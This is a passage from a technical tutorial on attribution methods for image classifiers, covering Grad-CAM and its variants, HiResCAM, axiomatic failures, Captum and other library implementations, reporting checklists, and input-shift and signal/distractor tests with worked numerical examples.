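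The score in step 2 can be any output with a gradient. For an image caption, Grad-CAM used the log-probability of the caption. One map highlighted the pizza and the man mentioned in the caption, but not a woman nearby. Grad-CAM was also applied to a network that answers questions about pictures, with a question about the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

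### Layer, enlargement and Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between recognising objects and preserving their positions. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps for "tiger cat" located the cat less accurately the earlier the layer. Early units respond to local features that many classes share, so a single weight per feature map carries little information about the class. In a 200-layer network, neighbouring layers gave similar maps, but the maps changed more where the feature-map grid shrank.

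Step 6 uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. It turns 196 numbers into 50,176 pixels, so the smooth outline of the blob comes from the interpolation, not the network. The maps can also lose fine detail. When Selvaraju and colleagues used them to train a segmentation program, it missed thin bicycles, and they suspect the coarse grid was the cause.

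Enlarging the map assumes that each cell represents the pixels beneath it. But each cell in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 takes input from an area 196 pixels wide, which is most of the photograph. The pixels that activated a bright cell may therefore lie some distance from the bright region.

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation image. For "tiger cat", the product shows the stripes and pointed ears, while the dog beside the cat disappears. All the fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, which hardly depends on the network's weights, so the result is safer to read as edges inside the region that Grad-CAM highlights than as proof that the network used the stripes.

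### A region with the wrong sign

Averaging the gradients in step 3 loses no information when the network uses global average pooling, because the gradients are all equal. Other networks can weight the same pattern differently in different places. A blue patch might count for "boat" at the bottom of a picture and against it at the top. Suppose a network has one 2 by 2 feature map, A1, and a last layer with a separate weight for each cell. These weights are also the gradients.

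| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | −1 | −4 | +2 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the top left 0.5 × 4 = 2 and highlights it as evidence for the class, even though the activation there lowers the score by 4. The weight is positive because of the three positive gradients, which belong to cells where the pattern does not occur and which add nothing to the score. In the CAM example, the gradient for the first feature map was 0.5 in every cell, and Grad-CAM also gave 2 at the top left. Grad-CAM therefore can't distinguish a network in which this activation raises the class score from one in which it lowers it.

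Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, solve this by leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds the products over the feature maps:

HiResCAM_ij = Σ_k A^k_ij × ∂y/∂A^k_ij

This is gradient × input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels, and it gives −4 in the example. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the products are exactly the terms, apart from the bias, that the network adds up to get the logit. This isn't guaranteed for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. In networks with global average pooling, such as the usual ResNets and DenseNets, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical pictures at the last convolutional layer.

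To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin therefore used variants of a ResNet and a DenseNet without this pooling. They showed workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps from the ResNet. For most classes, workers chose the Grad-CAM highlight more often than the HiResCAM one as bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger in 71 per cent of answers and the HiResCAM one bigger in 14 per cent. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with human-drawn outlines, at 31.8 per cent compared with 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM.

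For this network, HiResCAM shows the exact terms of the score, so the less accurate method did better both in people's impressions and against the outlines. This is a strong argument against choosing a method by how well its maps fit objects. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM's error made it look as if a network had used the heart and body wall to find lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

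### The original evidence for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested localisation on ImageNet. They kept the cells above 15 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right. Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the network's first answer is wrong, and top-5 error is the percentage for which all of its first five are wrong.

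| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, retrained VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |

Grad-CAM localized objects better than CAM when scored on the network's first guess, but worse when scored on its first five. It led on the first guess because its network classified more images correctly at that guess. Among the images each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's box was right for 62.5 per cent and CAM's for 64.3 per cent. The result supports using Grad-CAM to avoid retraining, but does not show that its maps are more precise.

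This localisation test reveals little about whether a map separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. In one of the paper's variations, taking the absolute value of every gradient erased that distinction but lowered the error from 59.7 to 58.2 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the maps looked slightly worse and that most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class.

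Two studies with human participants tested Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain Grad-CAM map. In one, 43 workers saw visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object and chose which of the two each visualisation showed. They were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Multiplying Guided Backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map clearly helped, but workers still chose the wrong object nearly four times in ten.

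In the other study, 54 workers compared the reliability of VGG-16 and AlexNet from their visualisations alone. VGG-16 is the more accurate network, but the workers saw only images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 means that VGG-16 is clearly more reliable, the mean rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Guided Grad-CAM helps people trust the better network. However, Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of the effect. The workers may also have preferred the tidier picture, and the study did not check whether either picture showed what actually determined the network's output.

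The most relevant test for faithfulness used occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the score. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between each method's maps and these changes was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods, but a correlation of about 0.25 is low. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard, because it misses evidence that appears twice in the image.

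### The dog in the airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues also made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10^(−20). Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, which the paper presents as robustness to adversarial noise.

The result shows that the feature maps still contained information about the dog and that the gradient of the boxer logit could be used to locate it. It doesn't explain why the network predicted "airliner". The two probabilities imply that the airliner logit exceeded the boxer logit by about 46. A change that mostly raised the airliner logit could produce this gap and leave the boxer map almost unchanged.

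The result shows that Grad-CAM can mislead someone who uses it to check a prediction, because a network can produce a convincing map of a dog even when it assigns the dog a very low probability. Software usually rescales each map to its own maximum, so the picture also doesn't show how weak the evidence was. To find out what went wrong in this case, a user would need the map for "airliner" or, better, for the airliner logit minus the boxer logit.

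### Which axioms Grad-CAM fails

Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, show that Grad-CAM violates the dummy axiom. They built a model that measures the similarity of two images but ignores the left half of one image's feature maps. Grad-CAM still highlighted the left half, because averaging the gradients spread the credit over the whole map. For example, suppose a map has two cells, each with an activation of 3, and the score is the value of the right cell. The gradients are 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives 1.5 to each cell even though the left one doesn't affect the score.

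Completeness fails for the same reason, and step 5 adds to the problem. On photographs of products, Hamilton and colleagues compared the total of each map with the change in similarity it should explain. Grad-CAM's average error ranged from 0.34 to 13.6 depending on the network, although the similarity can't exceed 1.

Grad-CAM violates sensitivity, as the plain gradient does, when the layers after the feature maps saturate. It violates implementation invariance because its heatmap depends on a hidden layer. For example, a network could mirror its feature maps from left to right and undo this in the next layer, which would mirror the heatmap without changing the output.

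Integrated gradients can fix part of this. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) averages Grad-CAM maps over images interpolated between a baseline and the input, which reduces saturation but still averages gradients over cells. Hamilton and colleagues instead apply integrated gradients to the feature maps, starting from zeros or another background, and keep a separate gradient for each cell. This satisfies the dummy axiom and completeness for the feature maps, and in the product test the total was off by at most 0.04.

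### Other ways to weight the feature maps

The best-known variants keep one weight per feature map but compute it differently. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) object in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM favours patterns that cover a large area. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells each detect parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. Activations and gradients are 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the two smaller parts almost vanish from the heatmap.

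Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. For a ReLU network with an exponential applied to the score, and apart from a factor common to all maps, the weight is

w_k = Σ_ij max(g_ij, 0) / (2 + g_ij × Σ_ab A^k_ab)

where g_ij is the gradient of the logit in cell (i, j). In the example, this gives 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The paper's illustration shows the three parts as equally bright, which the formula only approaches, but the small parts do become visible.

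Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients but can still give a region the wrong sign. For A1, the three positive gradients give a weight of 3 × 1/(2 + 4) = 0.5, so Grad-CAM++ also marks the top left with +2.

To test Grad-CAM++, Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, which blacked out the areas where the map was dark, and measured the percentage drop in the class probability. The average drop on ImageNet was 36.8 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6 per cent for Grad-CAM. But a map that is bright everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect score of 0, so the test favours large highlights. Thirteen people also preferred the Grad-CAM++ maps, but they were asked which map best described the object.

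Three other variants respond to the weaknesses of gradients more directly:

- XGrad-CAM starts from two axioms, sensitivity and a form of completeness, and chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying both. Its derivation covers only ReLU networks.
- Score-CAM uses no gradients, so saturated gradients can't affect it. It lays each feature map over the image as a mask, runs the network on the result and uses the score as the weight. This takes one forward pass per feature map, or 512 for the last layer of VGG-16.
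- LIFT-CAM, which Jung and Oh (2021) proposed in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to pass the logit back to the feature maps, with zeros as the baseline. The weight of a feature map is the sum of its cells' contributions.

The LIFT-CAM weights add up to the change in the logit when the feature maps go from zeros to their actual values. The values in the drawn map don't add up to this change, because LIFT-CAM multiplies each weight by the activations a second time. For A1, the weight of −4 has the right sign, but the value at the top left is −4 × 4 = −16 before step 5 removes it. With global average pooling, CAM already divides the logit exactly, and LIFT-CAM changes that division by giving extra weight to strongly active feature maps.

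Jung and Oh compared the variants on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. They measured the average drop and ran the insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels in order of attribution and so depend only on the ranking. Higher insertion scores are better, as are lower deletion scores and drops. The comparison also included Ablation-CAM, which weights each feature map by how much the class score falls when that map is removed.

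| Method | Average drop (%) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 0.443 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.53 | 0.435 | 0.097 |
| XGrad-CAM | 31.36 | 0.446 | 0.088 |
| Score-CAM | 29.91 | 0.435 | 0.100 |
| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 | 0.469 | 0.087 |
| LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 0.471 | 0.087 |

Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM did better than Grad-CAM on the average drop but worse on both ranking tests, so their advantage probably comes from brighter or larger maps. LIFT-CAM did best on all the tests. Ablation-CAM came close but needed much more computation. All the differences are modest.

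None of these variants satisfies the dummy axiom, because they apply a single weight to every cell of a feature map. In the two-cell example, LIFT-CAM gives 9 to both the cell the network uses and the one it ignores. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that the formula in Grad-CAM++ can make the map change abruptly when the image or the network's weights change slightly.

### Detectors and vision transformers

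Recent users have moved towards methods that treat each cell separately. *On Thin Ice* (2025) explains a wildlife detector for aerial photographs, where animals are often small, faint or partly hidden. It uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM, another method that multiplies activations and gradients cell by cell, because averaging over the whole grid would blur such small animals. Both methods are applied to the detector's score for one predicted animal, using the last block of the convolutional part. The detector has many more layers after that block, so the HiResCAM guarantee does not apply.

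Choosing a layer is harder in vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and mix information between the tokens through attention. A user can arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat the numbers at each position in the list as a feature map. But many vision transformers compute the class score from a separate class token. The patch tokens that leave the last layer then have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. The user has to choose a point before the last attention step that carries information from the patches to the class token.

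Even there, the map is harder to interpret than in a convolutional network. Attention can bring information from anywhere in the image into a token, so a bright cell doesn't show that the evidence came from that patch. Token activations can also be negative, unlike activations after a ReLU. A negative weight times a negative activation gives a positive value, so a cell can be bright because a feature is strongly negative there.

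## Running the methods in software and reporting them

Most people compute attributions with a library function instead of programming the method themselves. The call can be short because the library supplies default values for whatever the user leaves out, including the baseline and the number of integration steps. Two libraries can use the same method name for different calculations.

### From research code to libraries

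DeepLIFT's inventors published their own code. According to its description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, it includes the methods of the 2017 paper along with gradient × input, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients. The code supports a limited range of architectures, and the inventors refer users with other networks to other software. Ancona's DeepExplain, written for TensorFlow, took the more general approach of overriding the gradients of the nonlinearities.

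Later libraries offer many methods through one interface. Koenen and Wright name iNNvestigate, SHAP and Captum among the most popular. They wrote innsight because all of these require Python.

| Software | Works with | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| iNNvestigate | Keras | Gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| SHAP | Keras and PyTorch | DeepSHAP (as DeepExplainer), Expected Gradients (as GradientExplainer) |
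| Captum | PyTorch | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and others |
| innsight | Networks from R | Gradient methods, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| saliency, from Google's PAIR group | Any framework that supplies gradients | Integrated gradients, Guided IG, Blur IG, SmoothGrad, XRAI |
| pytorch-grad-cam | PyTorch | Grad-CAM and its variants |

Google also built integrated gradients and XRAI into its cloud platform. XRAI divides an image into regions and ranks them by the integrated gradients in each.

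Captum comes from Facebook, now Meta. Version 0.1.0 dates from 9 October 2019 and version 0.9.0 from 17 April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum*, so the library is still under development. It launched with a visual tool, Captum Insights, which at first supported only integrated gradients, according to Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum*.

### Why integrated gradients was easier to package

Integrated gradients needs only a score function and its gradient, which every deep learning framework can compute because training depends on gradients. Captum gets these gradients from PyTorch, and the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on the network's layers. The user can therefore pass any differentiable function, such as one that returns the difference between two logits.

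DeepLIFT, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation require the software to modify the backward pass at every nonlinearity. In PyTorch, it usually does this with hooks, which are small functions that run whenever a signal passes through a module (a layer created as an object). A ReLU applied as a plain function has no module for a hook to attach to. Hooks also don't work on models compiled with PyTorch's JIT compiler, so Captum's *FAQ* rules out DeepLIFT for these models.

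### One photograph through Captum

Captum's *Showcases integrated gradients on CIFAR10 dataset* applies the method to a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. The network predicts "ship" with a probability of 0.67 for a photograph of a plane. The example passes the true label as the `target` argument, so the heatmap explains the logit for "plane" rather than the network's prediction. To learn why the network predicted "ship", the user would need to pass "ship" as the target, or explain the "ship" logit minus the "plane" logit.

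Captum uses a baseline of zeros if the user gives none, and the example sets the same baseline explicitly. But the example first rescales the pixels from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, so zero is medium gray and black is −1. As a result, medium gray pixels get no attribution, but black pixels can.

When preprocessing subtracts an average colour and divides by a standard deviation, a baseline of zero represents that average colour, which is easy to overlook. Captum's *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models* preprocesses a photograph of a swan this way for ResNet-18 but describes the default baseline, zero, as a black image. Further down, it correctly describes the same value as gray when using it to cover patches of the photograph. A black baseline would be about −2.12 for red, −2.04 for green and −1.80 for blue.

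According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the default is 50 steps with Gauss–Legendre quadrature. This rule chooses 50 points and their weights to integrate any polynomial up to degree 99 exactly, which works very well for smooth functions. In a ReLU network, however, the slope along the path jumps. Near the middle of the path, the Gauss–Legendre points are about 0.031 apart, while 50 evenly spaced points are 0.02 apart. A jump of size 1 there can cause an error of about 0.016, compared with at most 0.01 for the midpoint rule, which Captum offers as `riemann_middle`.

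Captum returns the completeness gap only on request, under the name "convergence delta". In the plane example, the gap was 0.0243. The example doesn't print how much the logit changed between the baseline and the photograph, so we can't tell whether the gap is small relative to that change. It is within 5 per cent of the change if the logit changed by at least 0.49.

A call that explains "ship" (class 8) relative to black, with more steps, looks like this:

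```python
ig = IntegratedGradients(net)
attributions, gap = ig.attribute(
    image, baselines=-1.0, target=8, n_steps=200,
    internal_batch_size=50, return_convergence_delta=True)
```

### When the gap is large

The first remedy is to double `n_steps` until both the gap and the individual attributions settle. By default, Captum processes all the steps as one batch, so 200 steps require memory for 200 copies of the image. If this is too much, Captum's documentation suggests reducing the steps or setting `internal_batch_size`, which splits the batch into parts. The second option is better because it makes the computation slower but not less accurate.

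If more steps don't shrink the gap, it probably has another cause. A network still in training mode may switch off units at random, so it computes a slightly different function on each pass. Calling `net.eval()` first prevents this. Another check is to swap the input and the baseline. This reverses the path, so every attribution should keep its size and change its sign. If the size of the gap changes, the two runs explained different functions, perhaps because a second input, such as a text's attention mask, differed between them.

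A small numerical error on a toy example proves little about the software's accuracy. In *Manually calculating integrated gradient*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, Captum returns the exact values, 1.5 and −0.5, for the network ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2)) at (3, 1). But the gradient changes only once, exactly halfway along the path, so any even number of symmetrically placed points gives the exact result. The number of steps matters more for real photographs.

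The gap is also valid only if the attributions include the factor x_i − x'_i. Captum includes it by default, but with `multiply_by_inputs=False` it returns only the average gradients. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the attribution is then 0.5 instead of 1, so Captum reports a gap of 0.5 even though the integral is exact.

### DeepLIFT under one name

The original DeepLIFT code and innsight both offer the Rescale and RevealCancel rules. Captum's *DeepLift* supports only Rescale, with RevealCancel planned for a later release. Captum therefore can't reproduce the experiments in which RevealCancel did best.

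Even "Rescale" doesn't fully describe the calculation. As of June 2026, Captum's source code has separate rules for operations with two changing inputs, such as products and minimums. For these it averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change, as the Shapley value does. The smaller of two inputs at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), shows the effect:

| How the programmer writes the function | Attribution of x_1 | Attribution of x_2 |
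|---|---|---|
| x_1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2) | 1 | 0 |
| `torch.minimum(x_1, x_2)` | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both lines compute the same function with the same library, version and settings. The attributions differ only because the programmer wrote the model differently, which is a failure of implementation invariance in ordinary code.

Captum's max-pooling rule is also better than the one in the 2016 preprint. When the inputs change from (2, 5) to (2, 1), Captum's rule assigns the fall in the maximum to the second input, the only one that changed.

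Operations without a DeepLIFT rule are the greater danger, because the software usually uses the ordinary gradient for them without giving an error message. Captum has rules for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and several others, but none for SiLU, which the EfficientNet image networks use. PyHealth, a library for medical models, applies Rescale only to activations that act on one number at a time, and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. As a result, its attributions can add up to the wrong total when a network multiplies two activations. Captum's product rule prevents this error.

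According to Captum's FAQ, DeepLIFT does not work properly with ReLUs applied as plain functions, but the June 2026 source code handles them. A version that does not handle them would give x an attribution of 0 in the saturated network above. The gap between the total attribution and the change in output would then be 1, the whole change. Since DeepLIFT has no integration steps, a gap much larger than rounding error nearly always means that the software lacks a rule or has applied one wrongly. SHAP's DeepExplainer checks the total by default and stops with an error if it is off, while Captum returns the gap only on request.

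Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT stops with an error if a network uses the same ReLU module twice. Its hook stores the input and output of each ReLU during the forward pass and deletes them after using them in the backward pass, so they are gone when the backward pass reaches the same module again. The standard PyTorch version of ResNet-18 reuses its ReLUs in this way. Integrated gradients runs on it unchanged, but DeepLIFT requires the user to give each ReLU its own module first.

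### Smoothing, baseline sets and Grad-CAM

The same problem affects other methods. Captum's NoiseTunnel offers SmoothGrad, its squared version and VarGrad, according to *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021). Both image examples above use the squared version, which loses the sign of the attributions. In the swan example, plain integrated gradients uses 200 steps, but the smoothed version omits `n_steps` and so uses the default of 50. The noise added to the preprocessed image has a standard deviation of 1, which is about 22 to 23 per cent of the range from black to white and slightly more than Smilkov and colleagues recommend.

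The swan example also uses GradientShap, Captum's version of Expected Gradients, with the gray image and the swan photograph itself as baselines. About half of the 50 samples use the photograph as its own baseline. These samples contribute almost nothing because every x_i − x'_i is practically zero, so the attributions are about half the size they would be with the gray image alone. Replacing the second baseline with a different image avoids this problem.

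For Grad-CAM, Captum keeps negative values unless the user asks for the final ReLU, while pytorch-grad-cam removes them and rescales the map. If the user names no class, pytorch-grad-cam computes the map for the highest-scoring one.

Even integrated gradients varies slightly between libraries. Seldon's *integrated gradients* lists the Alibi library's defaults as 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, the same as Captum's, while Xplique's *Integrated Gradients* uses the trapezoidal rule. These differences disappear with enough steps, unlike those between DeepLIFT rules.

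### What to report

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions, as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It covers the calculation settings, as well as the axioms the method satisfies, test results and the known weaknesses that apply.

A sample report for integrated gradients describes a ResNet-50 with a blurred baseline and 200 steps, and gives an integration error below 1 per cent relative to a run with 2,000 steps. Comparing the individual attributions from the two runs also reveals errors that don't show up in the completeness gap.

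The list below covers the calculation settings and adds the library version, which isn't on the checklist. The last column applies the list to the plain integrated gradients map in the plane example.

| Item | What to state | Captum's plane example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Logit, probability or difference, and for which class | Logit for "plane", though the network predicted "ship" |
| Method and rule | Full name, including the DeepLIFT rule, and whether the result includes the factor x_i − x'_i | Integrated gradients, with the factor |
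| Baseline | Its values after preprocessing, what they look like, and its score | Zeros, which are medium gray; no score given |
| Steps | Number and integration rule | 50, Gauss–Legendre |
| Gap | Its size and the total change in the score | 0.0243; no total given |
| Smoothing | Version, noise level, number of copies and random seed | None |
| Layer | Input or hidden layer, and any enlargement | Input pixels |
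| Display | Sign, combination of colour channels, cap and colour scale | Signed colours over the photograph |
| Software | Versions of the attribution library and the framework | Not given |

The version matters because two common ways of installing Captum can give different releases. Anaconda's *captum* lists 0.8.0 as the newest version in PyTorch's channel, but pip offers 0.9.0. Versions of other packages can matter too. PyTorch's Captum tutorial requires Matplotlib 3.3.4 because later versions renamed the arguments of a drawing function that Captum used. Saving the full list of installed packages with the attributions takes one command and lets someone else repeat the calculation.

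## Testing with shifted inputs and irrelevant signals

One way to check whether an attribution is sound, and not just repeatable, is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the heatmap changes. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. This tests a property they call input invariance.

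### A shift that the biases cancel

A unit in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs and a bias b. If every input x becomes x + m, subtracting w·m from the bias cancels the shift:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All later layers receive the same numbers, so the weights, gradients and predictions don't change. Suppose a unit has one input, with a weight of 1 and a bias of 0. For an input of 0.8, it outputs 0.8. Shifting the input by −1 makes it −0.2, and raising the bias to 1 keeps the output at 0.8. The gradient is 1 in both cases, but gradient × input goes from 0.8 to −0.2.

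Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on images that store black as 0 and white as 1. They made a copy of the network for images that store black as −1 and white as 0, changing only the first layer's biases. Both networks were 98.3 per cent accurate. A method passed if it gave the same heatmap for both.

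| Method | Same heatmap? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes |
| Gradient × input | No |
| Basic layer-wise relevance propagation | No |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | No |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the lowest pixel value in the data | Yes |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution (explained below) | Yes |

The shift doesn't change the results of the plain gradient or Guided Backpropagation, because both depend only on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift affects neither. Gradient × input always gives zero to pixels whose value is zero, which are the black background in the original encoding and the white stroke of the digit in the shifted one. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose results it averaged.

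The two baselines for integrated gradients give different results because only one of them shifts with the images. That baseline is the lowest pixel value, which represents black in both encodings and is 0 in the original and −1 in the shifted one. For the single unit above, it gives an attribution of 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 for the original input and −0.2 − (−1) = 0.8 for the shifted input. With a baseline of zeros, the attribution changes from 0.8 to −0.2.

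### A cat in the heatmap

The shift can differ from pixel to pixel, as long as it is the same for every image. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues added a checkerboard to all the digits, and it appeared in the heatmaps from gradient × input and from integrated gradients, even with the lowest-value baseline. That baseline is a uniform image, so a black background pixel differs from it once a light square is added, and can then receive attribution.

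They also planted a hand-drawn cat. To make gradient × input produce a chosen heatmap ŝ for one image x, they solved for the shift at each pixel:

m = ŝ / (∂f/∂x) − x

If a pixel has a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 2, and drawing the cat requires an attribution of 1.4 there, the shift is 1.4/2 − 0.5 = 0.2. This raises the pixel to 0.7 and gives an attribution of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The shift was limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 so the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the heatmaps from basic relevance propagation and from integrated gradients with both baselines, but not in those from PatternAttribution.

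### Moving the baseline with the data

Integrated gradients passes all these tests if the baseline shifts with the data. Adding m to both the input and the baseline leaves every difference x_i − x'_i unchanged, and the shifted network has the same gradients along the shifted path. When the shift is the checkerboard, a black baseline must therefore become the checkerboard. DeepLIFT also passes if its baseline shifts, because every unit then has the same activations as before.

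*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* proved this result in 2011, before the test existed, for a family of path methods that includes integrated gradients, and called it affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later used the same property, the Fahrenheit-to-Celsius axiom, to single out the straight path. The shifted network also computes a different function of its inputs, f(x − m) instead of f(x), so the test doesn't reveal a failure of implementation invariance.

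On this view, the zero baseline failed because it represented an all-black image in the original encoding but an all-white one after the shift. Integrated gradients still gave correct attributions, but for a comparison with a white image instead of a black one. This argument defends the method well, but is less convincing as a defence of how people use it.

- Gradient × input and basic relevance propagation have zero built in, so the user has no baseline to move.
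- Moving a baseline keeps a comparison the same but doesn't show that it was the right one. A black baseline and a white one both pass when they move with the data, and they can still give different heatmaps.
- The user has to know how someone encoded the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues point out that anyone would notice a cat in a heatmap of a digit, but a similar artifact in a model of sound or text could go unseen.

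Checking the baseline's score helps with the last problem. In the single-unit example, the unit outputs 0 for the zero baseline in the original encoding and 1 in the shifted one, so the zero baseline no longer follows Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to choose a baseline that scores near zero. Subtracting the average training image before the first layer also cancels any constant shift. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues accept that such normalisation would have prevented many of the methods from failing here, but object that it deals with one transformation at a time.

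*Feature salience* (2026) found that pixel encoding also affects attributions for trained image classifiers. It used photographs with translucent watermarks that either indicated the class or were unrelated to it. Attribution methods assigned the watermarks substantially less importance when low numbers stood for bright pixels than when high numbers did. The paper concludes that attributions depend mostly on how much a structure stands out in the image, and less on the statistical associations the network has learned.

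### Signal and distractor

The shift test deliberately adds something irrelevant to the input. Real data already contain irrelevant parts, and a trained model learns to cancel them. Building on a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and others about linear models of brain recordings, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) examine how this affects attributions in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*. They call the part of the input that carries information about the target the signal, and the rest the distractor.

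In their example, the target is a number y, and the input has two features:

x = y × (1, 0) + ε × (1, 1)

The signal y is only in the first feature, while the distractor ε is in both. A linear model with weights (1, −1) recovers y exactly, since x_1 − x_2 = (y + ε) − ε = y. If y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5.

| Method | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
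| Gradient × input | 2.5 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2.5 | −2 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.5 | 0 |

In every row except the plain gradient's, the attributions add up to the output of 0.5. But gradient × input and integrated gradients give x_2 a large attribution, although it contains only distractor. Their attributions to x_1 also include the 2 units of distractor in it.

The weights are a poor guide to the signal because their direction depends largely on cancelling the distractor. If the distractor's direction changed to (1, 2), the weights would have to become (1, −0.5). If instead the signal moved from the first feature to the second, the weights would only change sign, to (−1, 1). A saliency map takes absolute values, so it would look the same before and after the move. The weights alone are therefore not enough to find the signal, and an explanation of it has to use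 the data.

Noise that is independent across features does not have this effect. No choice of weights can cancel it, and training favours small weights that point in the signal's direction. Gradients would then be a better guide, so it matters how often real networks have to cancel structured distractors.

### Learning the signal from the data

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues estimate the signal separately for every unit. For a linear unit with output y = w·x, they measure how each input varies with the output over the training data:

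a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

The vector a is called the pattern, and a × y is the estimated signal. In the example, x_1 rises by 1 on average when y rises by 1, while x_2 doesn't vary with y, so the pattern is (1, 0). Adding a constant to the inputs doesn't change a covariance, so these methods pass the shift test.

A ReLU complicates this because it blocks negative values, so the weights only have to cancel the distractor for inputs that activate the unit. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues therefore compute one pattern for active cases and another for inactive ones. With E₊ for the average over inputs that activate the unit, the active pattern is

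a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]))

Two methods use these patterns in an otherwise ordinary backward pass:

- PatternNet replaces each weight vector w by the pattern a₊ and produces a picture of the signal.
- PatternAttribution replaces w by the product of w and a₊, feature by feature, and produces attributions.

For the two-feature example, PatternNet and PatternAttribution both give (0.5, 0). They differ if the signal direction is (2, 0), which makes the weights (0.5, −0.5). PatternNet then returns the signal, (1, 0), while PatternAttribution returns the signal's contribution to the output, (0.5, 0). They also differ if the second feature is a copy of the first and the model ignores it. PatternNet highlights the copy because it varies with the output, but PatternAttribution doesn't because the copy's weight is zero.

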